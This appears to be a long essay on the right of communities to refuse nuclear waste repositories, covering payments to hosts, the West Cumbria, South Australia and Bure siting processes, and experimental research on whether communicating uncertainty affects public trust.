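Ignace received C$10 million in May 2026 under the hosting agreement it had signed two years earlier. That is more than C$8,000 for each of the township's roughly 1,200 residents. nuclear-news reports that members of Wabigoon Lake received payments in March 2025 from money NWMO had given their government for reaching a milestone. Critics object that a poor community can hardly refuse such sums, so its agreement reflects its need for money more than its view of the repository.

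Free Grassy's *Opposition to potential nuclear waste storage site in northwestern Ontario mounts* describes a reporter asking whether money might have influenced Ignace's council. Pastore, a township representative, replied that there was "no way" such a small tax base could support work on so large a project. This is a good defence of paying for studies and staff, but a lump sum for hosting needs a separate justification. The usual one is that people who accept a burden for the whole country deserve something in return, and that refusing to pay them would do little to protect the poor.

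Offering money does not reliably win consent, either. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for a repository for lower-level radioactive waste. About half said they would accept it. When the interviewers added an offer of yearly compensation, support fell to about a quarter. The economists thought the offer had displaced a sense of civic duty. People may also have taken it as a sign that the risk was greater than they had believed. The offer was hypothetical, so it is uncertain how residents would have responded to a real one.

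One test of a funding arrangement is whether a community would get the same money after saying no. Review grants pass if they continue whatever the reviewers find, while payments for agreeing fail. Sweden took an unusual approach in 2009, shortly before SKB chose between Östhammar and Oskarshamn. SKB's owners agreed to invest up to 2 billion kronor in the two municipalities, with about three-quarters going to the one that did not get the repository. The losing municipality would therefore get something for its years of work, and neither had much financial reason to play down its doubts in order to win. But both had to stay in the process to benefit, so some financial pressure remained.

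### Neighbours and people not yet born

Dryden is the regional centre near the Canadian site and expects much of the pressure on housing and services. The City of Dryden's *Socioeconomic Impact Statement* puts the site about 55 kilometres away. NWMO classes the city as a "significant neighbouring community" and has offered it up to C$462,208 towards the cost of negotiating an agreement on benefits, according to Prokopchuk's *Dryden could get over $460K as it negotiates nuclear agreement*. The city can negotiate over the repository's effects but has no vote on the repository itself. In a comment to the assessment agency, filed under *Deep Geological Repository (DGR) for Canada's Used Nuclear Fuel Project*, a resident complained that the two host communities had had their say and Dryden had not.

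Policy Options (2025) reports that the Assembly of First Nations asked NWMO to adopt a much wider rule and get consent from every affected First Nation, including those in the same watershed and along the transport routes. NWMO says that transport beyond the site is not part of the project and that other federal rules cover it. Someone who lives beside the highway would reasonably see the trucks and the repository as one plan, even if the law treats them separately.

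Giving every community a veto could prevent a repository from being built. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty communities each have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of one another. The chance that all of them agree is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The fuel would then probably stay at the reactors, where people did not vote to keep it for centuries. Since some group has to bear the risk without having chosen it, limiting the veto to fewer communities can be defensible. But the fewer communities have a veto, the more an implementer gains by giving it only to its supporters, which is what Eagle Lake accuses NWMO of doing.

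Neighbours can also have rights short of a veto, such as review funding, a place in stretching sessions and a binding agreement on roads and housing before construction starts. A nation with rights over the land has a stronger claim to refuse than a city worried about its hospital, even if the city is closer.

People born thousands of years from now cannot vote under any arrangement, including one that leaves the fuel where it is. Their main protection is a safety standard that applies to them as strictly as to people alive today, as the Swedish risk limit is meant to do. Such a standard protects their health but does not give them a choice. Nearer generations can have some choice, because NWMO does not expect to ship fuel before 2043. A new local vote before the first shipment would include many people who were children at the time of the 2024 votes, and all the waste would still be above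 ground.

### Designing the right to refuse

The three countries gave communities quite different means of reaching a decision.

| | Sweden | Finland | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the community's review | A state-run fund, financed by reactor owners | No dedicated fund | NWMO, through agreements with each community |
| When the host gave its consent | 2020, after the regulator's review | 2000, after a preliminary safety opinion | 2024, before the federal assessment |
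| Whose refusal the rules recognised | The host municipality | The host municipality | The municipality and Indigenous nation that NWMO recognised as hosts |

The Swedish funding arrangement is the easiest to recommend. Those who created the hazard should pay for reviewing it, but through a body they do not control, and the amount should be fixed before any reviewer reports. Under a direct agreement, a community that criticises the implementer has to ask it for next year's money. NWMO may never abuse this power, but residents cannot be sure that it doesn't influence their consultants.

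The community should choose its own reviewers, but it may be tempted to pick people who tell it what it wants to hear, either that the project is dangerous or that the jobs are safe. One precaution is to hire one specialist who broadly accepts the implementer's case and another who doubts it, and to publish both reviews with the implementer's answers. The regulator's two groups of copper reviewers disagreed, and readers learned more from the disagreement than they would have from either group alone.

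It is harder to decide when the right to withdraw should end. An early deadline spares the implementer the risk of spending billions and then being refused, but residents must decide when they know least. A later deadline gives them better evidence, although by then jobs and contracts may depend on their approval. Sweden's timing seems better than Finland's, because Östhammar could see the regulator's review and the court's objections before it voted. Keeping a second site available until then also helps. SKB had two finalists until 2009, and NWMO could have kept South Bruce in reserve if its neighbours had agreed.

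An implementer should publish the rule for who counts as the community before it knows how anyone will vote. The rule could be based on rights over the land, distance from the site, shared water and expected effects on services, and it should say which of these gives a veto and which gives a right to negotiate. An independent body should hear appeals from those left out before the site is chosen. Eagle Lake had to take its appeal to court after the site was announced, when a ruling in its favour would mean reopening the choice of site.

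## How presentations of uncertainty lost public trust

A right to refuse a project is of little use to people who cannot get a clear, honest account of it, and even a good account does little for those who believe the decision has already been made. Organisers in West Cumbria, South Australia and eastern France faced both problems between 2008 and 2016.

Nuclear waste programmes sometimes lost public trust because they explained uncertainty badly. They made claims sound more certain than the evidence allowed, disclosed important facts too late, or left people to rely on a single source. In other cases, people had reason to think that their answers would not count or that the organisers had not earned the right to ask. Better evidence and clearer writing can improve a poor explanation, but they don't help residents who have no power to refuse.

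### West Cumbria: rock that nobody had ruled out

In 2008, two years after CoRWM recommended geological disposal, the British government invited communities to discuss hosting a repository. Three councils came forward: Copeland, the borough that contains Sellafield; neighbouring Allerdale; and Cumbria County Council, which covered both boroughs. They set up the West Cumbria Managing Radioactive Waste Safely Partnership to advise them. The partnership's 17 members included seven councils, three trade unions, the farmers' union and the national park authority, but no environmental campaign group (Copeland Borough Council, 2013).

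*The Final Report of the West Cumbria Managing Radioactive Waste Safely Partnership* (2012) followed three years of reading, expert evidence, independent reviews and three rounds of public engagement. About 2,300 people and organisations responded to a consultation that ended in March 2012 (Rodgers, 2012, *Final report for Cumbria nuclear waste repository group*).

The trouble began with a geological screening that the British Geological Survey completed in 2010. Its criteria mainly concerned resources people might one day drill for, such as coal and groundwater. The UK government explained that the geologists did no new fieldwork and made only a "first cut" to remove obviously unsuitable ground. The Environment Agency and reviewers chosen by the Partnership checked the work. The government's announcement, *Geological report of West Cumbria published*, was also accurate and described the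 aim as avoiding unnecessary work in clearly unsuitable areas.

But passing such a test only slightly raises the chance that a district is suitable. Suppose 10 districts in 100 have suitable rock, and a screening removes 20 unsuitable districts because they contain coal. Each remaining district then has a 10 in 80 chance of being suitable, or 12.5 per cent, up from 10 per cent. A resident who hears that geologists have screened the area and not ruled it out may reasonably assume that the chance has risen much more.

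David Smythe, a retired Glasgow geophysicist who had surveyed rock near Sellafield for Nirex in the 1990s, thought the government was wrong to seek volunteers before searching systematically for suitable geology. In lecture slides, he argued that none of the guidelines he reviewed, from bodies including the International Atomic Energy Agency, put volunteering first. He wanted a site with simple geology and a low hydraulic gradient, and thought every locality in West Cumbria had a problem.

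The hydraulic gradient is, roughly, how steeply the water table slopes. It matters because of Darcy's law, in which the flow of groundwater (q) equals the rock's conductivity (K) multiplied by the gradient (i):

q = K × i

The water table is steep beside the Lake District mountains. A slope of 1 in 20 drives fifty times as much water through a given rock as a slope of 1 in 1,000. However, conductivity can differ between rocks by a factor of a million or more, so a rock with low enough conductivity could make up for a steep slope. Smythe's point about the mountains was sound physics, but it could not by itself rule out every block of rock in two boroughs, and a desk study could not show that a good block existed.

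The Partnership asked a consultant, Jeremy Dearlove, to review submissions from Smythe and another critic, the Edinburgh geologist Stuart Haszeldine. Dearlove thought that the evidence did not yet rule out the whole of West Cumbria. Smythe published a rejoinder in June 2012. He also objected when Richard Shaw of the British Geological Survey, debating Haszeldine on the radio, said that the area "offers potential". Smythe considered this a predetermined opinion without supporting facts, and thought it would make it harder for the Survey to reach a different conclusion later.

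Dearlove and Smythe were largely applying different burdens of proof. Dearlove asked whether anyone had shown the area to be hopeless, while Smythe asked whether anyone had shown it to be promising. The Partnership could have presented this to the public as a choice about how much evidence to require before going further. Instead, residents saw geologists contradicting one another, with the national survey apparently on one side.

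Smythe's comparison with other countries was stronger for Sweden than for Canada. SKB knew that suitable rock was widespread in Sweden before it invited municipalities, whereas NWMO studied the rock in Canada after communities had volunteered.

Ipsos MORI polled about 3,000 Cumbrians by telephone in 2012. In Copeland 68 per cent supported taking part in the search, compared with 51 per cent in Allerdale and about half in the rest of the county. The question was about a search from which the councils could withdraw, so supporting it was not a vote for a repository. The poll also cannot show what people would have thought after hearing Smythe and Dearlove argue.

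The councils had to decide whether to enter stage 4 of the process to identify a site (Smith, 2012, *West Cumbria Managing Radioactive Waste Safely (MRWS) Final Report*). On 30 January 2013 the executives of both boroughs voted to continue, but the county's cabinet voted against by seven to three. The government had agreed that it needed consent at both levels, so the search ended.

County councillors were worried about the geology and about the Lake District's reputation. They also objected that the right to withdraw existed only as government policy, which a later government could change. This problem was probably the easiest to avoid, because ministers could have put the right into law before asking the county to trust them through several more stages.

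### The next British search

The government's second process, set out in 2014 and revised in 2018, answered some of these complaints. The implementer published geological information for the whole country before inviting communities to take part, after a panel convened by the Geological Society had examined its method. Communities received money for local projects, and a repository would need a final test of public support. A community partnership now needs only one of the area's main councils, so it is harder for one council to stop the search. This prevents a repeat of January 2013, but partly by weakening the power to refuse that people had used.

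NWS dropped Allerdale in 2023 because it found too little suitable rock there, which showed that a community's willingness would not override unsuitable geology. In Lincolnshire, discussion had centred on a disused gas terminal at Theddlethorpe until January 2025, when NWS turned to farmland a few miles inland. People who had spent years discussing an industrial site now had a different proposal to consider. The county council withdrew that June, leaving two partnerships, both in Copeland. As of late 2026, no community has taken the final test.

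### South Australia: a proposal that depended on money

South Australia has no power reactors. In May 2016 a royal commission led by Kevin Scarce, a former governor of the state, recommended that the state pursue a business taking other countries' nuclear waste. The scheme involved 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste, mostly used fuel, and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste, according to The Ecologist's *No way! South Australians reject international nuclear waste dump*.

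Organisers in Canada and Sweden could tell people that the waste already existed and had to go somewhere. In South Australia, the main reason to accept other countries' waste was income, so the economic forecast mattered as much as a safety case. The consultancy Jacobs MCM had projected revenue of A$257 billion and costs of A$145 billion. The surplus would have vanished if customers had paid 44 per cent less. No country had ever run such a service, so there was no market price for judging how likely that was.

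Jay Weatherill, the state's premier, wanted the public to help decide. First, a jury of about 50 randomly selected people chose which parts of the commission's report the whole state should discuss. Officials then visited 120 places, and a much larger jury met on three weekends in October and November. The government asked the larger jury under what circumstances, if any, the state could take in other countries' nuclear waste.

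The newDemocracy Foundation, a research group, designed the juries, and the company democracyCo ran them. *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (Carson, 2017) gives the foundation's account, which is unusually frank for an organiser. Carson, the foundation's research director, writes that it had advised the government against "selling" an outcome, but that much of the official publicity was one-sided. Jurors showed this publicity to the facilitators as proof that the government had already decided. On the first day, speakers spent their time explaining how the royal commission had worked, and jurors learned too little about what would be built.

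### One study, with its authors' interests disclosed late

On 3 November, three days before the second jury reported, ABC radio drew attention to who had written the business case. Two of its six authors, Charles McCombie and Neil Chapman, were president and vice-president of an association that promoted shared underground repositories. Mark Parnell, a member of the state's upper house, asked that day whether the premier would postpone the verdict so that jurors could consider this (Parliament of South Australia, *Nuclear Waste*, 2016), but the jury finished on schedule.

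SBS News' *Nuclear dump modelling biased* reports that Scarce denied any conflict of interest on the grounds that the two were not the commission's only source. Economists had also reviewed the modelling for the commission, but it had commissioned only one business case, and a reviewer who checks a model usually works within its assumptions. Few people know enough about multinational repositories to estimate the cost of one, and many of those who do would like to see one built. This doesn't prove that the figures were wrong, but it is a reason to disclose the experts' interest on the first page and pay for a second estimate.

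A parliamentary committee commissioned an outside review, but it was dated 11 November, five days after the jury had reported. NECG's *Review of Jacobs MCM Report* (2019) summarises its findings. The first six years of work would have cost several hundred million dollars before the state decided whether to invest. The reviewers instead recommended a series of "decision gates", so that the state would check for fatal flaws at low cost before paying for studies of sites and licensing. They also found several assumptions that the original study might not have covered adequately. These findings would have been useful to the jurors, some of whom might have answered differently if they had been judging a staged plan with an early exit.

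### How the jurors chose their witnesses

The foundation wanted jurors to choose the witnesses, because a government that picks the experts can steer the answer. The critics' account comes mainly from *Inside the 'chaos' and 'bias' of the citizens' jury* (Manning, 2016). Manning, a political scientist who appeared as a witness and favoured further investigation, called the witness selection "bizarre". After the first day, each juror took home short biographies of 160 people, drawn up by a group of 12 organisations. Late on the second day, the organisers put another 40 names on a wall without biographies and gave each juror five red stickers to place beside the names they wanted.

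A small group can easily dominate this method, even without bad faith. The 328 jurors had 1,640 stickers for 200 names, an average of about eight per name. If 30 jurors agreed on the same five names, each of those names would start with 30 stickers, nearly four times the average. Choosing witnesses one at a time also leaves nobody responsible for the balance of the whole list.

The jurors did not choose an economist who could explain the royal commission's financial model. democracyCo then added three witnesses to fill gaps, including one on the modelling and one on radiation and health. Some jurors felt manipulated. InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016) reports that Brett Aylen, an architect on the jury, said the additions would have been more acceptable if the company had announced in advance that it might make them. Emma Lawson, who ran democracyCo, replied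 that jurors had written down questions on these subjects but had not picked anyone who could answer them.

Both Lawson's point about the gap and Aylen's about the rule were correct. The repair also came too late to work well. Manning writes that Mike Young, former chair of the commission's economic modelling committee, had 12 minutes to present the scheme, while opposing economists had more than 100 over the day. Manning adds that jurors heard only one view from Aboriginal people, although opinions differed.

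The jury's size made its work harder. newDemocracy had suggested a large jury so that a broad cross-section of the state would consider a complex and emotive subject. Carson later thought it should have run seven local juries of 40 to 50 people for several days before bringing them together. The state had allowed six months for a programme that needed about two years. Sessions ran late and left less time for writing. Some jurors put red dots on their name tags to signal a fixed "no", and the foundation noted about 30 comments from people who felt intimidated.

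InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016) reports that the official advisory board had similar concerns about the jury's size and witnesses, and heard that some jurors had pressured others during the writing of a minority report. The board said it had not chosen the method, and newDemocracy found that it did not have the final say in practice. So when jurors complained, no single body was clearly responsible for fixing the problems.

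### The verdict and Aboriginal consent

In the jury's report, two-thirds of members rejected the opportunity under any circumstances, and a third supported pursuing it under stated conditions. The jurors considered the commission's economic assumptions unsubstantiated and its forecasts too optimistic. They also wrote that Aboriginal people had not consented and that the government should accept their refusal.

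No presentation of the evidence could have dealt with that last objection. Britain tested nuclear weapons at Emu Field and Maralinga in South Australia in the 1950s and contaminated Aboriginal land. People whose families had lived with the results had good reason to discount a new promise of safety, whatever a groundwater model might show.

Parliament of South Australia's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission* (2016) records a statement in which Weatherill acknowledged this history and said that trust was the central theme of the jury's concerns about the economics. The opposition had meanwhile withdrawn its support. Weatherill offered a referendum if that support returned, followed by a final veto for the Aboriginal community on whose land a facility might stand. He should have made such an offer at the start. It came nine days after the verdict, too late to reassure anyone who had taken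 part, and he abandoned the scheme the following year.

### France: a debate about a decision already in law

Andra, France's radioactive waste agency, plans to put the country's most dangerous waste in clay about 500 metres beneath the border of the Meuse and Haute-Marne departments, near the village of Bure. The project is called Cigéo. In 2005, participants in a first national debate favoured keeping long-term storage as an alternative to deep disposal. The following year, parliament made reversible deep disposal the reference solution.

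French law also requires an independent commission, the CNDP, to run a public debate on large projects. *Projet de centre de stockage réversible profond de déchets radioactifs* (2014), the Commission particulière du débat public's official report on the Cigéo debate, begins by explaining that two laws governed the debate. One let people ask whether the project should go ahead, but the other had largely settled that question. Opponents concluded that the debate was for show, and in May 2013 they disrupted the first meetings so thoroughly that the police stepped in. At a later hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the chair asked whether the debate had really taken place.

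Andra was less to blame here than parliament. It had asked for the debate when its design was firm enough to discuss but still open to change. But an implementer can only offer to discuss how to build a repository, and many of the people at Bure wanted to discuss whether to build one at all, so clearer slides about the clay would not have kept the meetings going.

Timing was also a problem. On 16 May, the day after the debate opened, the nuclear safety authority issued an opinion that raised questions Andra had yet to answer. CNDP's *Bilan du débat public projet Cigéo* gives the need for those answers as one reason for extending the debate by two months. The extension was sensible, but anyone who read Andra's material in the first week did so without the regulator's questions.

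The commission replaced the 14 planned public meetings largely with online discussion. According to *Le rôle des médias dans le débat sur la gestion des déchets* (2014), newspapers and broadcasters relied mainly on institutions and gave less space to independent experts and citizens. Opponents meant the disruption as a protest against official control of the debate, but it may therefore have given official sources more of the coverage.

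### What seventeen citizens advised

The CNDP also convened a citizens' conference of seventeen lay people, nearly half of them from the two departments. They met over two weekends in December 2013 and January 2014, and on a third weekend questioned witnesses they had chosen. CNDP's *Avis du panel de citoyens* (2014) contains their unanimous opinion and the full programme.

The programme is a good model for explaining a dispute. In most technical sessions, the steering committee paired a speaker from Andra or a public body with a critic. For example, a specialist from the state's nuclear safety institute described the risks of accidents during operation, a critical engineer responded, and Andra then answered. The committee told Andra's speaker to list everything in the design that was not yet final. The second weekend, which covered the risks in detail, opened with an economist explaining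 what a risk analysis is and what its limits are.

The panel was "not hostile in principle" to Cigéo, provided Andra first got satisfactory results from full-scale tests in real conditions. It saw no urgency, because the waste would have to cool for at least 60 years before disposal. That is true of the hottest waste, but Cigéo is also meant to take intermediate-level waste that needs no such wait, so the argument was weaker than the panel thought. The panel's doubts about the timetable were better founded. Andra had planned to apply for permission in 2015 and open the site in 2025, but it did not apply until January 2023.

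Panel members also noticed where the experts contradicted each other. The site was not supposed to have exceptional underground resources. Andra said that tests had shown low flows of hot water, while Geowatt, a consultancy working for the local information committee, thought it would be economical to use the heat. The panel asked for studies independent of Andra. It declined to give an opinion on cost because it lacked information. It also objected to the phrase "future generations", because its own members had already inherited waste from the previous generation.

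Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Commission nationale du déni du public*, an opponents' critique, complains that the CNDP had moved a public debate into "a bunker". The word is unfair to the seventeen panel members, but the complaint has substance. A small panel can examine evidence that a hall of 300 people cannot, but it does not give the other 283 a hearing. Local people also had no legal means of refusing what the state decided, as the organisers' own programme notes, and the panel could not give them one.

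When Andra (2014) announced in May how it would proceed, it cited the panel's opinion, but it cited the 2006 law on whether to dispose of the waste at all. It proposed starting with a pilot phase, which parliament wrote into law in 2016, according to the Assemblée nationale. ANCCLI (2025), the association of local information committees, still traces the pilot phase to citizens' requests in 2013. It wants international experts to report independently on the phase before parliament decides whether operation should continue.

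This is more influence than most lay panels have had, but the panel wanted the tests before the official authorisations. The pilot phase instead starts after the government has authorised construction, when stopping would mean writing off the shafts and tunnels. Organisers who adopt a panel's recommendation should tell its members about such a change and ask whether they still regard the changed version as their advice.

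### Does a refusal show that deliberation worked?

Iain Walker, who directed newDemocracy, said that those who had accused it of manufacturing consent should "eat their words". Carson also counts the result as evidence that a citizens' jury is not a rubber stamp. Their argument is reasonable, because approval is worthless if the process could not have led to rejection, and nobody called the referendums in two Swedish municipalities failures when voters there said no. The South Australian jurors also saw that the forecast depended on untested assumptions, and specialists with much more time later had similar worries.

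But the jury's independence from the government does not show that it reasoned well. A survey of 4,000 South Australians, which Weatherill cited, found 43 per cent in favour of pursuing a facility and 37 per cent against. Even if every undecided respondent had turned against it, opposition would have reached only 57 per cent, compared with about 67 per cent on the jury. With 328 jurors, chance would normally explain a gap of only about five points. So either some supporters changed their minds, or the jury differed from the public to begin with. The jury's question was also broader than the survey's, which may explain part of the gap.

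Manning suspected that people who loathed nuclear power were more willing to give up three weekends. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* also described the jury as weighted towards those who opted in. Carson replies that strong views were about as common among jurors as in the wider community, at roughly 5 per cent. Nobody can settle this now without a record of each juror's views on the first morning. CPRN had asked Canadians about nuclear energy when it recruited them in 2004, and asking jurors in Adelaide a similar question would have taken a minute each.

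The size of the majority matters less than whether its reasons supported its answer. Doubts about the business case were a good reason to refuse the scheme as proposed, but not to refuse it "under any circumstances", because a better study could resolve them. The lack of Aboriginal consent supports a much firmer no, at least for as long as that consent is withheld. If the jury's report had linked each reason to the answer it supported, the government could have seen which objections it could address and which it should respect.

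Cumbria's refusal can be defended as a success for the procedure, because the councils had a right to stop and one of them used it, for reasons that ministers could understand and partly fix. But the decision was a vote among ten cabinet members and went against what the opinion poll suggested, so we can infer little from it about what residents would have concluded after studying the geology. In France, the panel gave a conditional yes even though trust in the wider debate had collapsed. Neither acceptance nor refusal is therefore a good measure of trust. An organiser could instead ask people on both sides, before anyone knows the result, whether they would regard a verdict against them as fairly reached.

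### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Kind of failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hear "not ruled out" as "suitable" | West Cumbria | Explanation | Say what the test could not detect, and which finding would end the search |
| A body that should be neutral argues one side in public | West Cumbria | Both | Let the project's advocates make the case, and keep the neutral body for questions of fact |
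| One study carries the main argument | South Australia | Explanation | Pay a separate team for a second estimate, and state all authors' interests at the start |
| A major review is due after the discussion begins or ends | South Australia, France | Explanation | Wait for it, or ask for a provisional verdict and reconvene |
| Organisers add witnesses after participants have voted | South Australia | Standing | Publish the rule for additions before the vote, and check the balance of the whole list |
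| Official publicity argues for the project | South Australia | Standing | Withdraw it, and have supporters and critics edit the replacement together |
| A law or an earlier decision has already settled the main question | France | Standing | State what remains open and who could reopen the rest; if nothing is open, don't call it a debate |
| The right to refuse is missing, or is only a promise | All three | Standing | Put it into law before asking anyone to take part |
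| The people affected have suffered from an earlier project | South Australia | Standing | Acknowledge the harm and seek their consent first, before asking the wider public |

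## Testing whether openness about uncertainty builds trust

The lessons from West Cumbria, South Australia and France come from case histories. There was only one Adelaide jury, so nobody knows how much it would have helped to disclose the consultants' interests on the first page. Researchers can measure this kind of effect in an experiment by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a text, then asking everyone the same questions. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their answers can be attributed to the text.

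Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on whether people trust a speaker less for admitting uncertainty. Few concern nuclear power or its waste, and most take only a few minutes.

### What to measure

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Ask people to explain the result, and ask questions that have right answers |
| Trust | Ask separately whether the source is honest, whether it is competent and whether its figures are reliable |
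| Warranted trust | Show people sound and flawed claims, and see whether they trust the sound ones more |
| Acceptance | Ask whether the project should go ahead, or count votes |

Warranted trust is the hardest to measure, because it depends on the source as well as the audience. Suppose people rate their trust in a sound safety case and a badly flawed one on a scale from 1 to 7. After a polished presentation, they give both 5.5. After a franker one, they give the sound case 5.0 and the flawed case 3.5. The franker presentation lowers average trust from 5.5 to 4.25, but only it helps people tell the two cases apart.

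A yes vote measures only acceptance. A resident of South Bruce could have voted yes for the jobs while doubting NWMO's figures.

An experiment on nuclear power shows that trust and acceptance can even move in opposite directions. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, gave 1,034 British adults one of two texts about building a new nuclear power plant. One used the government's arguments for the plant, while the other described both risks and benefits, stated the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings.

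Readers of the balanced text rated both the information (4.92 against 4.70 out of 7) and its producers (4.63 against 4.35) as more trustworthy than readers of the persuasive text did. But readers of the persuasive text were more in favour of building the plant. The study didn't measure support beforehand, so the persuasive text may have raised it or the balanced text may have lowered it. The organiser of a lay panel should not prefer the persuasive text, though someone promoting a repository reasonably might.

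The gains were small, with a *d* of 0.17 for trust in the information and 0.20 for trust in its producers. Here *d* is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. With a *d* of 0.20, a randomly chosen reader of the balanced text would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the persuasive one about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the texts had the same effect.

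The gain came mostly from people who began with neutral or negative views of nuclear power. In a companion experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, most participants already viewed the vaccines favourably, and the two texts produced similar trust overall. Balance therefore seems to matter most to the audience waste agencies find hardest to reach. But the balanced text differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which of them sceptics valued.

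### Ranges and vague caveats

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested how admitting uncertainty, on its own, affects trust. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, others saw the figure with a range, and others saw it with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives readers' average trust on a seven-point scale.

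| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across four experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the number (*d* = −0.15) and had almost no effect on trust in the source (−0.03). The vague caveat reduced both more (−0.55 and −0.21). The researchers then tested a range in a live BBC News article in October 2019. Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions, it had no significant effect on trust in the unemployment rate or in the statisticians.

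A larger experiment had similar results. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested how 10,519 people responded to COVID-19 statistics. The participants came from 12 countries, according to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, while a vague caveat lowered trust in both.

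Van der Bles and colleagues also found that adding the word "estimated" did not make a figure seem any less certain, so an agency that relies on the word has not really disclosed its uncertainty. Nor did people see a figure as more uncertain when its range was twice as wide. If their trust were warranted, a wider range should have made them more cautious. An organiser who gives SKB's range for the corrosion dose should therefore also say whether it is wide enough to affect the decision.

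Earlier experiments were less encouraging. In 1993 Branden Johnson, who worked for New Jersey's environment department, and the psychologist Paul Slovic gave each of 272 people in Eugene, Oregon, an invented news story about a cancer risk. *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (Johnson and Slovic, 1994) reports that this first test failed because, among people who had noticed a risk figure in a story that gave no range, 58.5 per cent said they had read a range. After further tests with clearer stories, the researchers tentatively concluded that discussing uncertainty made an agency look more honest but less competent. Readers in the first test also thought the agency more honest when it put the risk at one in a thousand than at one in a million. SKB's main results are around one in 80 million, so some people may distrust them simply for being so low.

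Johnson and Slovic (2003), in *Public Response to Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Estimates*, summarise work with 949 volunteers in Oregon and 213 people living near factories in New Jersey. Depending on the study, people who took a range as a sign of competence or honesty equalled those who did not or outnumbered them by up to two to one. These results are milder than the paper's opening warning that citizens tend to think a body that gives a range is incompetent, dishonest or both. About half of the Oregon volunteers said they would believe the highest number in a range. That matters little for SKB's corrosion scenario, where even the highest figure is far below the limit, but it would matter a lot for a range that crossed the limit.

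The most recent overview, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies had found no effect individually, and the result was the same for the seven with the soundest designs. Most studies used invented communicators, who had no past behaviour for people to judge. This is a serious gap in the evidence for nuclear waste, where residents may remember twenty years of dealings with the same company.

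An average near zero can also hide opposite reactions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected a caveat to reduce trust among people whose beliefs the evidence supported and raise it among people whose beliefs the evidence contradicted. Van der Bles and her colleagues had found no such split with migration figures, but they had asked people whether they liked immigration, not whether the figure matched their beliefs. If the 2025 explanation is right, admitting uncertainty about a repository would lower trust in SKB somewhat among its supporters and raise it somewhat among its critics.

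### Disagreement among experts

People may react differently to a range, which expresses one group's uncertainty about its own estimate, than to experts who contradict one another. Gustafson and Rice (2020) separated the two in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, which covered 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Reports of disagreement accounted for most of the negative effects on belief and credibility, and had no positive ones. Gustafson and Rice conclude that technical uncertainty, such as a range, had only positive or null effects, although their own table includes early work by Johnson and Slovic in which ranges reduced perceived expertise.

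Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined the results of 43 articles and found a different pattern. Technical uncertainty (*d* = −0.15) and expert disagreement (−0.12) made attitudes slightly less favourable, but neither had a significant effect on credibility. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility (0.09). The attitude result for technical uncertainty comes from only three comparisons, so it is weak evidence against the earlier review.

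If specialists disagree about how copper will crack, a listener who learns this should become less sure that the canisters will last, so a fall in belief is not always a failure of communication. Many experiments on disagreement concerned climate change or vaccines, where giving a few dissenters equal space misrepresents the science. Gustafson and Rice describe a study of vaccines and autism in which a caveat accompanied by the true weight of evidence made people think scientists were more certain. This supports telling a lay panel how many specialists hold each view.

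But the numbers may not be enough. When Johnson and Slovic described a case in which most scientists thought a risk was low and a few thought it was higher, most of the Oregon volunteers assumed the worst and doubted the majority of scientists.

The way people explain a dispute may partly account for this. Nathan Dieckmann and Johnson studied whether lay people attribute scientific disputes to incompetence, to bias or to a world that is complex and partly random. In the earlier New Jersey survey, only 14 per cent chose limited scientific knowledge alone as the reason experts disagree about industrial risks, while 18 per cent chose the organisations the experts work for. Another 55 per cent thought that incompetence, self-interest and limited knowledge all contributed. Participants in a session on copper will therefore probably want to know who paid for each experiment. An organiser should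 tell them at the start, and then explain what the scientists would disagree about regardless of who paid them.

### When the evidence changes

A repository programme lasts for more than a century, so some of what its engineers say today will turn out to be wrong. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people an invented statement from a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, then told them that new evidence had overturned this finding. The authority lost less trust if it had communicated uncertainty at the start. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result from Batteux and colleagues, who told people that a vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said. Trust fell less if the first message had conveyed uncertainty.

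This is the best experimental argument for openness, but most other studies could not have detected the effect. Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), a journalist's account of the recent overview, notes that almost all the experiments measured trust immediately after people read the text. An agency that admits a doubt today may gain nothing until the doubt proves justified, and by then it may have a different director.

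Nobody knows how far these results extend to deep uncertainty. A range around last month's unemployment rate describes something that statisticians could in principle count. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) observed that little was known about how people respond to uncertainty over the quality of the evidence. Someone who hears that a groundwater model may be wrong faces something closer to this second kind of uncertainty.

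### Surveys about nuclear waste

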